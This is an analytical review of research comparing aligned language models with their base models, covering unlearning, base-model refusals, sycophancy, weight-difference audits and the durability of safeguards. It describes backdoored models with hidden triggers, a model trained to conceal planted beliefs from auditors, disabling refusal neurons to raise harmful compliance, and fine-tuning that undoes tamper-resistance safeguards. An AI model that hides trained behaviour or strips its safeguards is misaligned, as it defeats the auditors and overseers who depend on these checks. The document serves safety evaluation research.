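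They attribute this to a component shared by the model's internal representations of different facts. Training on answers from one part of the vocabulary shifts all of these representations in the same direction, which makes every answer in that part more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an old question a raw score of 5, the best other answer from set A a 3, and the best answer from set B a 2. A shift that adds 4 to the score of every answer from set B raises the best one to 6, so the model now gets the question wrong. But the right answer still ranks first among those from set A, and subtracting the shift makes it the top answer overall again.

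The shift goes away because the model rescales each representation to a fixed length, so as the shared part grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. At first this helps with the new facts, because the model has not yet learned them and its individual predictions are wrong. Once it has learned them, the shift interferes, so training reverses it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and no single correction can undo them.

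Two interventions support this account. Subtracting the common shift from a transformer trained on the invented biographies prevented the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. Alignment training also pushes a model toward one region of possible answers, those with the openings and tone of an assistant, so it might hide knowledge in a similar way. But Palit and colleagues studied only facts, and alignment could work differently.

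A small repair can also show that knowledge survived fine-tuning. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left a fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and added a network about 0.13% of the model's size to correct its final internal state. The repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests. A network that small can't hold much of what a 7-billion-parameter model knows, so most of the knowledge behind those scores must have been in the fine-tuned weights.

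The 93.4% doesn't measure how much the repair recovered, though. If the fine-tuned models had already kept 90% of the base score, the repair would have recovered only about a third of the loss. Tang and colleagues also needed the base model to measure how each fine-tuned model had changed. Their models had learned narrow tasks through adapters instead of undergoing full alignment training.

Research on unlearning offers a test that works without the base model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained each model on paragraphs about the forgotten subject that left out the answers to the test questions. If the model then answers those questions correctly, the paper counts the information as suppressed rather than removed. However, a model might work out some answers from the related text. Training a model that never knew the subject on the same paragraphs would show how often this happens.

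When retraining doesn't bring back the answers a model has unlearned, that result depends on how long the researchers retrained it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that unlearned five topics and was then retrained on two of them. Its accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* defines forgetting as irreversible if a large drop in performance remains after a restricted amount of relearning. In this literature, "irreversible" therefore usually means that the loss persisted after a particular amount of retraining.

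Internal measurements might save some of that effort. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measures how accessible forgotten knowledge is inside a model before relearning. Models with more accessible knowledge needed fewer steps to recover it, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The measure predicts how readily a model recovers overall, but not which facts will return. It also stops being reliable once developers train a model to lower it. A stronger penalty on accessibility lowered the measure, but more of the knowledge came back after relearning.

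The same approach could test what alignment training erases. Researchers would start with questions that a base model consistently answers correctly and its aligned version gets wrong. After trying several prompts, they could retrain the aligned model on half of the questions and test it on the rest, then do the same with a control model that never learned the answers. If the aligned model answered many more of the held-out questions correctly than the control did, most of those answers were probably still in its weights. If it didn't, the answers might be gone, or recovering them might take longer or different training.

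## Is the base model a clean picture of a model without alignment?

Many base models learn to refuse harmful requests without any alignment training. Researchers who compare an aligned model with its base still usually treat the base as a model whose values no one has shaped yet.

### Base models that refuse

In 2024, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

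The team also looked for a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the base and chat models appeared to share it. Strengthening the pattern made the base models refuse far more, and suppressing it nearly ended their refusals. For these two models, alignment training seems to have reinforced a mechanism that was already present after pretraining.

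LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the instructions, even though its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, often statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Suppressing the refusal direction didn't stop them, so alignment training may have changed the mechanism more in this older model. However, LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

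Newer base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, measured base-model refusal rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, tested base and instruct models on 200 other harmful requests. Refusal rates were 29.5% for the base version and 85.5% for the instruct version of Ministral 3 8B, 47.5% and 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 97.5% and 100% for Qwen3.5 9B. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports little refusal in an OLMo base model on 60 harmful prompts, while all four later checkpoints refused nearly all of them.

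Part of this spread probably comes from how researchers prompt the models. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were claims of inability. The opening of the answer also matters. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared two openings for Olmo 3 7B's answers that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Harmful content appeared in 42.4% of answers to unsafe requests with one opening and 0.2% with the other. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on what kind of document the prompt and opening resemble.

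Yu and colleagues tried to show that the refusals come from a specific part of the network. In each of their three base models, they found a set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that seemed to produce refusals. Switching off these neurons cut refusals to below 1% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off random sets of the same size did much less. But the search favoured sets whose removal left the model compliant, and the random sets were not selected in this way. A fairer control would be a set that the same search found for some unrelated behaviour.

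### How alignment gets in early

Developers filter pretraining data, and this alone can make refusals more likely. The technical report for Gemma 2 describes filtering to reduce unwanted or unsafe text. Suppose 100 web pages contain a request for something dangerous, followed by the requested help on 60 pages, a refusal on 20 and a change of subject on 20. If a filter deletes 50 of the 60 pages with help, 20 of the remaining 50 pages contain a refusal, so the refusal rate in the data doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone adding a refusal.

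The web now also has many conversations with AI assistants, including their refusals, and a model trained to predict this text learns that assistants often decline requests. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, and says that nobody can rule out training on other models' outputs for newer ones such as Llama and Mistral. These conversations can't easily explain LLaMA 1's refusals, however, because its training data are too old. A base model can also learn to refuse from people who decline requests online.

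Some developers deliberately add assistant-like text to pretraining data to improve a model's abilities. The Qwen2 report describes mixing instruction data into pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Wang and colleagues showed that midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, can strongly shape a base model. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay", and starting an answer with that word makes the base model much better at mathematics. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the training. When they started the retrained model's answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

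This experiment establishes a cause for reasoning but not for refusals. When the base model's answer opened with an apology, its internal activity became more like its activity on refusals in the training data. Wang and colleagues didn't edit those refusals and retrain, which would have tested whether they caused the base model to refuse.

Alignment can also be a deliberate aim of pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up roughly 1% of the training data. They asked each base model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The added documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

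The researchers had generated the documents from the test questions, so a better guide is the result on other questions, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The starting figures are less alarming than they look, because a model that guessed between the two options would score 50%. The extra documents may have given the model a consistent preference when it barely had one, rather than corrected a bad preference.

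The difference persisted after both models received the same alignment training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. This gap comes from the pretraining data, so comparing each aligned model only with its own base would not reveal the cause.

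### Models with no unaligned ancestor

In these experiments, most of the benefit came from documents added in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could keep a checkpoint from before that point. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of documents from the start of training. Another aligned model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the reflections. The only checkpoint from before this influence is the set of random weights the model started with, which can't produce meaningful text.

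For comparison, Minder and colleagues trained one model on the same documents in the same order but without the reflections, and another that got the reflections only near the end. All the models then had the same post-training. The model that got reflections from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas than the one that got them late, and the gap grew from about 4 percentage points in a small experiment to 19 in a larger one. The larger experiment used both a bigger model and more data, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

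Even this base model isn't aligned in everything it writes. Each reflection followed a special marker, so the model could learn the aligned persona as one of many and still continue a villain's speech in character.

A model might also lack an unaligned ancestor because its developer trained it largely on another aligned model's outputs. Suppose that 90% of the harmful requests in its pretraining data come with answers from a model that refuses 95% of them, and the other 10% come from web pages that refuse 5%. A base model that matched this mixture would refuse

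0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

or 86% of harmful requests, before any alignment training of its own. The model that wrote the answers presumably had a base model, but that is a different network, and nobody could reach it by reversing the new model's training.

It's hard to know how many current models fit this description. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 models had a second pretraining stage of mainly synthetic text and some heavily filtered web data. Their first stage was mostly filtered web text, so a checkpoint from the end of that stage, if Microsoft kept one, could still be a fairly unaligned ancestor.

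If a model has no such ancestor, reversing its alignment training would not remove its safe behaviour. The base model in the example, even if recovered perfectly, would still refuse 86% of harmful requests. If elasticity is real, it would pull the aligned model toward refusing, and training the model to comply with everything would move it away from its base. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b-base answers requests that gpt-oss-20b refuses, but this doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b-base resembles OpenAI's real base model, which might also refuse them.

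### What the difference from the base measures

Suppose a base model refuses 40% of harmful requests and its aligned version refuses 95%. The difference of 55 percentage points measures the effect of the last stage of training, not all the alignment in the model. If the same model would have refused 5% with pretraining data that taught it nothing about refusing, then pretraining contributed another 35 points. The 5% figure is usually unknown, because nobody has trained a model on such data for comparison.

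The 55-point gain also depends on where the base model started, so it isn't a fixed measure of the alignment training. The same training might also have brought a model from 5% to 95%, a gain of 90 points. A small gain can mean that the base model left little room for improvement. For Qwen3.5 9B, the gain in Peng and colleagues' figures is only 2.5 points, and harder requests would be needed to find out whether alignment training did more than that.

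In their reversal experiments, Huang and colleagues left the already partly aligned base version of Qwen3 8B out of the safety tests. But they kept Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version refused nearly half of the requests in Peng and colleagues' test, so returning that model to its baseline doesn't necessarily return it to a state without alignment.

The base model is still the right reference for measuring what alignment training did, because it is the model as it was just before that training, however it was pretrained. Comparing the aligned model with a cleaner one would mix the effects of alignment training with those of different pretraining data. But the comparison with the base model supports only claims about the last stage of training, and its result depends on how researchers prompt the base model. With Pythia, one prompt gave a base refusal rate of 13% and another gave 100%, so the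 measured gain could be large or zero.

### Following the checkpoints

Comparing successive checkpoints shows more than comparing the first with the last. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests. These are some of the percentages of answers that a judge model labelled unsafe:

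| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, the final Instruct model's rate of unsafe answers is 25.6 points lower than the base model's. Across the series, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate by 30.6 points and later training raised it by 5.0. Direct preference optimization, which came between the two stages in the table, raised the rate in both branches.

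Of the base model's answers, 39% were unsafe, and the other 61% may include answers that wandered off the subject as well as refusals. Training that makes a model better at answering can therefore raise the unsafe rate, and other training can lower it. Among checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model, the one trained to follow instructions gave 10.3% unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, the one trained on mathematics 35.1%, and the one trained on general tasks 55.7%. Some of the difference between a base model and its aligned version may therefore come from training that wasn't aimed at safety.

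Researchers could extend the same approach back into pretraining, since the developers of Olmo 3 also published its earlier checkpoints. Measuring refusals before and after midtraining would show how much that stage increased them. Very early checkpoints would be hard to interpret, because a model that can't yet answer questions will give few harmful answers even if it never refuses. Researchers would therefore also need to measure how well each checkpoint answers harmless requests.

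A mechanism is harder to track through the series than a score. Yu and colleagues followed their refusal neurons through early safety training of Llama 3 8B, starting each search from the previous checkpoint's result. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. But independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 26%, so many different sets of neurons can pass the same test. The fall may be partly due to the search finding a different set each time.

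Models with similar scores can also respond differently to later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained six copies of a partly pretrained model on different text for the final 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Identical preference training then cut refusals by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on text about safety.

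The safety text had affected the model in a way that the scores after fine-tuning didn't show. The protection almost disappeared when those 500 million tokens came after about 4 trillion others instead of 49 billion, so a small amount of safety text may do little at the end of a full-sized pretraining run.

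## Which questions about safety training need the base model for an answer?

Someone who calls a model's safety training strong may mean that the final model is safe, that training changed it a lot, that the change would survive later training, or that training is holding back abilities that would otherwise be dangerous. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Only the amount of change is, by definition, a comparison with the base model.

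Let R(M) be the share of harmful requests that a model M refuses on some fixed test, and let C(M) be its score on a test of dangerous skills. The four quantities are then:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety of the final model | R(aligned) |
| Effect of training | R(aligned) − R(base) |
| Durability | R(aligned, after later training) ÷ R(aligned) |
| Capability without safeguards | C(aligned, with refusals removed) |

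Suppose developer A's model refuses 60% of harmful requests before alignment training and 95% after it, while developer B's goes from 5% to 90%. A's final model is safer on this test, since it fails to refuse 5% of the requests and B's fails to refuse 10%. B's training had the larger effect, raising the refusal rate by 85 percentage points compared with 35 for A's. These numbers don't show which model would keep refusing after further training, or which would be more dangerous if it stopped.

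How much more B's training did than A's depends on the scale used to measure it. A's training cut failures to refuse from 40 in 100 to 5, a drop of 87.5%, and B's cut them from 95 in 100 to 10, a drop of 89.5%. These drops are nearly equal, but A's training multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 13, while B's multiplied them by 171. An evaluator who has the base model still has to choose a scale and justify the choice.

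An evaluator can also use the base model when measuring durability. Suppose the same later training lowers both models' refusal rates by 15 points, leaving A's at 80% and B's at 75%. By the formula in the table, both keep about five-sixths of their refusals. But A's model has lost 43% of the gain from alignment training, while B's has lost only 18%. The share of the gain lost is useful for judging a training method, but someone deciding which model to use would care more about the final refusal rates.

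### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Developers often need to know where a model's behaviour came from, and the final model's score doesn't show this. Sycophancy, for example, is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Many researchers blame it on preference training, since people tend to reward answers that agree with them. If the base model is already sycophantic, changing the preference data may not be enough to fix it.

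In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, each with its base model. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim about the answer, and varied who made the claim. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. When a user in a conversation objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept the answer, but every post-trained checkpoint dropped it more often than its base did. Deferring to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, while giving way in conversation seems to come from alignment training.

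Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are more or less sycophantic than the models trained from them. Yao and colleagues think part of the reason is that researchers usually count changed answers. Suppose a base model gives the right answer three times the probability of a particular wrong one, and the aligned model gives it 20 times the probability. If a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by five, the base model changes its answer, but the aligned model still favours the right one by four to one. A count of changed answers would suggest that alignment training had made the model less sycophantic, although the claim changed the odds by the same factor in both models. Yao and colleagues avoid this by measuring the shift in log-odds and by comparing questions on which a model was about equally sure of its answer.

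The base model can also help locate a change inside the network. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the transformer components that carry information between positions in a text. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong answer. For each head, they copied its output from the run without the suggestion into the run with the suggestion, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. A set of heads in earlier layers carried the user's opinion, and a set in later layers retrieved the answer the model then gave.

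They then repeated the analysis on the base model. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer heads. The answer heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.117 and 0.118). The opinion heads that were strongest in the aligned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Alignment training therefore seems to have amplified an existing mechanism for taking in opinions without changing how the model retrieves answers.

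Picking the heads that are strongest in the aligned model probably doesn't explain the doubling, though it could exaggerate the increase by favouring heads that happened to score high there. Across all the early heads, a regression of the aligned model's effects on the base model's had a slope of 1.33 and a correlation of 0.68. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two spreads, so the effects varied about twice as widely in the aligned model. A more important limit is that Chen and colleagues used only questions on which both models gave in, so they could compare how the models give in but couldn't measure how often alignment training makes them do so.

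Results can also depend on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the training of three model families. In SmolLM3, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of giving up a correct answer for a wrong one from 24.5%, at the midtraining checkpoint just before it, to 53.4%. The base model's rate was even higher, so comparing the fine-tuned model only with the base would show a decrease. To isolate the effect of a particular stage, such as safety training, an evaluator needs the checkpoint from immediately before that stage, which may not be the base model.

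### A trend that final models can hide

Testing the base model can also reveal a trend that the final models' scores alone would not show. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted those responses better than its post-trained version did.

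The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These gaps are small but have grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. The two trends partly cancel out in the final models, so anyone who followed only those models might conclude that post-training had little effect.

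Greater certainty can't fully explain why post-trained models predict people's choices worse than base models do. It would lower the probability they give to less common choices, but it wouldn't by itself change their top prediction, so their accuracy should stay the same. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell too. However, their comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show whether safety training contributed to the gap.

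### Where did safety training not reach?

Comparing an aligned model with its base at each token can show where training changed little, which is how researchers found that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. In their work on incomplete safety learning, Bach and colleagues looked for something more specific than KL divergence, which averages over the whole vocabulary. They call a token base-favoured if

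π_base(token | text so far) > π_aligned(token | text so far)

and treat these tokens as signs that safety training was incomplete. On harmful requests, they counted about 45 of them near the start of an answer and 35 from around the fifteenth token onwards. On harmless requests the counts were 30 and 25. The most frequent were mainly formatting, such as line breaks, brackets and the marker that ends a text.

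Base-favoured tokens are better read as signs of what alignment training changed than of what it preserved. A token is base-favoured when the aligned model gives it a lower probability than the base model does, which means that training made it less likely. Suppose the base model starts a harmful answer with "Sure" 40% of the time and the aligned model does so 1% of the time. "Sure" is then base-favoured, although training has nearly eliminated it. A token that training left untouched has the same probability in both models, so it doesn't count. Wherever the two models differ at all, some tokens must be base-favoured, because each model's probabilities sum to 1. If the measure tracks how much training changed, we would expect the higher counts seen on harmful requests and at the start of answers.

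The counts may not isolate the effect of alignment training either. For this analysis, Bach and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the aligned one. These models come from different releases, so if the names are right, some of the difference in counts comes from pretraining.

Penalising base-favoured tokens almost eliminated harmful answers when Bach and colleagues fixed an answer's opening in advance. The penalty is proportional to the gap between the base and aligned models' raw scores for a token, so it pushes the aligned model further in the direction that alignment training had already moved it. This can work whether or not the tokens mark unfinished learning. The method requires running the base model alongside the aligned one, so the researchers also trained a similar correction into the aligned model's weights. On a harder version of the test,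 with longer fixed openings, this cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 90.1% to 14.8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's from 85.9% to 44.3%. The base model was therefore useful for improving safety training, even if the count of base-favoured tokens is a doubtful measure of how complete that training was.

### Auditing by subtraction

An auditor with both the base and fine-tuned weights can search for changes without knowing in advance what to test. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. For two matrices in each layer, they find the 20 directions in which the difference is largest. They then run ordinary conversations through the model, record the normal range of activity along each direction, and flag any text whose activity falls outside that range.

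The method was tested on models with backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the answers given after a trigger and wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary text. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the answers given after a trigger, perhaps because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations.

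Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the method without the base model, by looking for the main directions in the fine-tuned weights themselves. They used five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning. With the base model's weights subtracted, the method had caught 99–100% of triggered answers in all five. Without subtraction, it still caught all of them in two models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three, and false alarms rose to about 10%. For the model at 7%, flagging texts at random would have worked slightly better. Fine-tuning changes weights very little, so the largest patterns in the final weights probably come mostly from pretraining and can hide what was added later.

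The two researchers then audited ordinary instruction-tuned models. They had another model describe the texts that most strongly activated each direction, and counted keywords in the descriptions. "Refusal" appeared for 5.5% of directions in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6% in OLMo 7B. They take this to suggest a stronger focus on safety in Llama and Qwen. The audit also pointed to emoji as a focus of Qwen's training. When tested, Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies that could suit one, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

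The number of directions that mention a subject is a poor measure of how much of the training covered it. Politics appeared in about 2–4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but no direction's description mentioned it. The method is more useful for choosing what to test than for measuring how strong the safety training was.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) do a similar subtraction on outputs, which doesn't require access to the weights. They run both models on ordinary web text and, at each position, list the tokens whose raw scores rose most between the earlier model and the later one. Tokens that recur hint at what the later model learned. One test used a model that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The list included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For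 instance, "chocolate" ranked near the top because one belief was that reward models favour recipes containing it.

That model was built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which already had alignment training. To find the added beliefs, an auditor needs to compare the model with the instruct model and doesn't particularly need the pretrained base. The same is true when a developer adds safety training to an existing assistant.

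Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one doesn't always show what caused a difference between them. Researchers often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into features, and a feature that looks new may come from the texts used to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to check this by adapting the tool in stages. For example, researchers can first run the base model on the fine-tuning texts, then switch to the fine-tuned model. A feature that appears before the switch can't have come from fine-tuning.

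### When only the final model matters

People use the final model, and for many decisions its history doesn't matter. A company choosing an assistant for its staff should prefer A's model to B's if this test covers the requests the company worries about, even if A's alignment training contributed little. The same applies to a regulator who wants to limit how many harmful answers reach the public.

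Judging developers by the gain in refusals from base to aligned model could reward less careful data filtering. Base models can learn to refuse during pretraining, and developer A's may refuse 60% of harmful requests because A filtered its data carefully. Ranking developers by gain would put developer B ahead, and A could improve its rank by filtering less.

### Part of the gap comes from the prompt

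Developers train assistants on conversations in a chat template, and a base model may never have been trained on that markup. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produce gibberish. Its comparison therefore used plain text for the base model and the chat template for the instruct model. The word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's answers to introspective questions and 34% of the instruct model's, but the paper acknowledges that the difference mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format.

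Testing both models in both formats would help to separate them. Suppose the refusal rates are:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 30% |
| Aligned model | 60% | 95% |

The gap is 75 points when each model gets its usual format, 65 when both get the template, and 40 when both get plain text. The template adds 10 points even to the base model's score, so 10 of the 75 points are a prompting effect and shouldn't be attributed to alignment training. But the aligned model gains 35 points from the template, and most of that gain is probably learned, since alignment training taught it to act as an assistant when given that markup. The plain-text comparison leaves this out. An evaluator should report which comparison they made, and preferably all three. If the base model produces only gibberish with the template, its 30% score means little and the models can't be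 compared in that format.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran this kind of test on 120 pairs of base and aligned models, comparing how well each model predicted more than 10,000 decisions people had made in games such as bargaining over money. With each model in its usual format, the base model won 9.7 comparisons for every one it lost (91%). The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 (83%) when both models got plain text and 5.3 to 1 (84%) when both got the chat template, so the format explains some of the base models' lead but not most of it.

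The three ratios may cover somewhat different pairs, because Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair in which a model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers. The ratios also don't reflect how large each win was. The direction of the result depends on the task, since aligned models won 4.1 to 1 on games that people played only once. Still, this comparison is the best evidence here that a gap between base and aligned models can survive a change of format. Binz and colleagues' results also support that conclusion. Their main comparison used no chat template for any model, and adding one made the instruction-tuned models even worse at predicting people.

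Giving both models the same plain prompt could be unfair to instruction-tuned models, which learned to answer questions rather than complete sentences. For this reason, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) retested 21 of them in their own formats. Another option is to show the base model some solved examples. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's base version by 20 to 54 points, depending on the set of questions. Without them, an evaluator would have credited much of that ability to instruction tuning. The examples were less effective at getting the base model to write its reasoning in numbered steps, which it did at most 22% of the time.

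Chen and colleagues matched their prompts more carefully than most. The base model had no chat template, so they gave it plain text to complete. Their main experiments used a user's statement such as "I believe the answer is (B)", but a base model hasn't necessarily learned that "I" refers to a user who is talking to it. They replaced this with "The answer is (B)" and reran the instruct model with the same words. The instruct model kept its chat template, however, so the template could still account for some of the difference in the opinion heads. Running the instruct model without the template would show how much.

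The new wording also changed what they were testing, because a bare statement is closer to a claim in a document than to a user's opinion. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt. When a user only expressed doubt and named no alternative, the instruct model relied on a largely different set of heads, sharing only four of the top ten. Chen and colleagues didn't look for those heads in the base model, so their finding that the mechanism predates alignment training may not extend to that kind of sycophancy.

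### Could a recovered model stand in for the base?

When the base model is unavailable, an evaluator might measure the effect of alignment training against a recovered model instead. Let e be the recovered model's error on the test, R(recovered) − R(base). Then

R(aligned) − R(recovered) = [R(aligned) − R(base)] − e

and the whole error passes into the measured effect with its sign reversed. If the recovered version of A's base model refuses 45% of requests when the real one refused 60%, A's training appears to have added 50 points instead of 35. Using more test prompts doesn't reduce this error, because it is a property of the recovered model.

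Training an aligned model to comply with harmful requests might leave it refusing less often than its base did, which would make alignment training look more effective than it was. If some trace of alignment remains, the model might instead refuse more often than its base, and alignment training would look less effective than it was. The measurement can also easily become circular. If researchers expect base models to refuse 5% of requests and stop the recovery training when the model reaches that rate, they will always find that alignment training accounts for everything above 5%.

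A recovered model could still be good enough for a rough comparison. Suppose trials on models with public bases show that a recovery method estimates the base model's refusal rate to within 10 points. A's effect would lie between 25 and 45 points and B's between 75 and 90 (it can't exceed 90, because no base model refuses less than 0% of requests). That is enough to conclude that B's training did more. A 10-point error would be too large for a model like Qwen3.5 9B, whose refusal rate rose by only 2.5 points in Peng and colleagues' test. The 10-point limit can also be relied on only if the model in question resembles the ones in the trials.

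Auditing by subtraction is much less forgiving. If someone makes a recovered model by further training, its weights are the aligned weights plus some update U. Subtracting the recovered weights from the aligned ones then gives

W_aligned − (W_aligned + U) = −U

which describes the recovery training and tells the auditor about alignment only if U happens to undo what alignment training did to the weights. That is unlikely, since Glass and colleagues found that refusals could return while more than 99% of the weight edit that had suppressed them stayed in place. A base model recovered from several siblings is the exception. In Horwitz and colleagues' preference-trained Mistral models, the remaining error in a typical weight was about a millionth of the change that training had made, so an auditor could subtract those weights almost as if they were the originals.

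## Can the durability of safety training be tested without the base model?

Durability is how well safe behaviour survives later changes to a model, so it can be measured without the base model, by comparing the aligned model with later versions of itself. An evaluator can fine-tune a copy of the aligned model, test it at intervals, and plot how often it still behaves safely.

The earlier durability formula compares only the refusal rates at the start and end of this curve. Suppose two models refuse 90% of harmful requests at the start and 10% after 500 steps of further training. One stays at 90% for 400 steps and then drops to 10%, while the other drops at step 50. Their durability ratios are identical, but the first model's average refusal rate over the run is 74% and the second's is 18%.

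Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, use this kind of average. They test a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning and compute

score = average over the run of [ safety(t) × capability(t) ]

where t is the training step. Multiplying by capability lowers the score of a model that is safe only because it has stopped working. One of the eleven models they tested was a version of Llama 3 8B with TAR, a safeguard meant to stop hazardous knowledge from returning. It averaged 0.917 on safety but 0.144 on capability, and came last. Safety here was the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong, so guessing among four options would give 0.75. A score of 0.917 suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer at all.

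This version of the curve measures what a model knows, while a curve for safety training would measure refusals or harmful answers. Small differences between models are also unreliable, because each benchmark had only 100 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. For example, another defended version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316.

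Safety doesn't always decline steadily during fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruct models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data, then less common again. For both 8-billion-parameter models, the final rate was close to the starting rate, so testing only before and after training would have missed the temporary rise.

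The judge model can cause some of the movement in such a curve. After training on multiple-choice questions, one Qwen model answered harmful requests with single letters, and the judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. A refusal rate, by contrast, can understate harm because it doesn't show how bad the remaining answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini still refused many requests after fine-tuning, but sometimes produced threats and sexual insults when it did answer.

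### How much depends on the tester

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the developers' tests of the TAR safeguard. The developers had reported that after three kinds of fine-tuning, the model scored between about 25% (chance) and 45% on hazardous biology questions. Qi and colleagues ran each test five times with different random seeds. The reported scores fell within the range of these runs, but the best run in every test exceeded 60%, close to the score of the original model without the safeguard.

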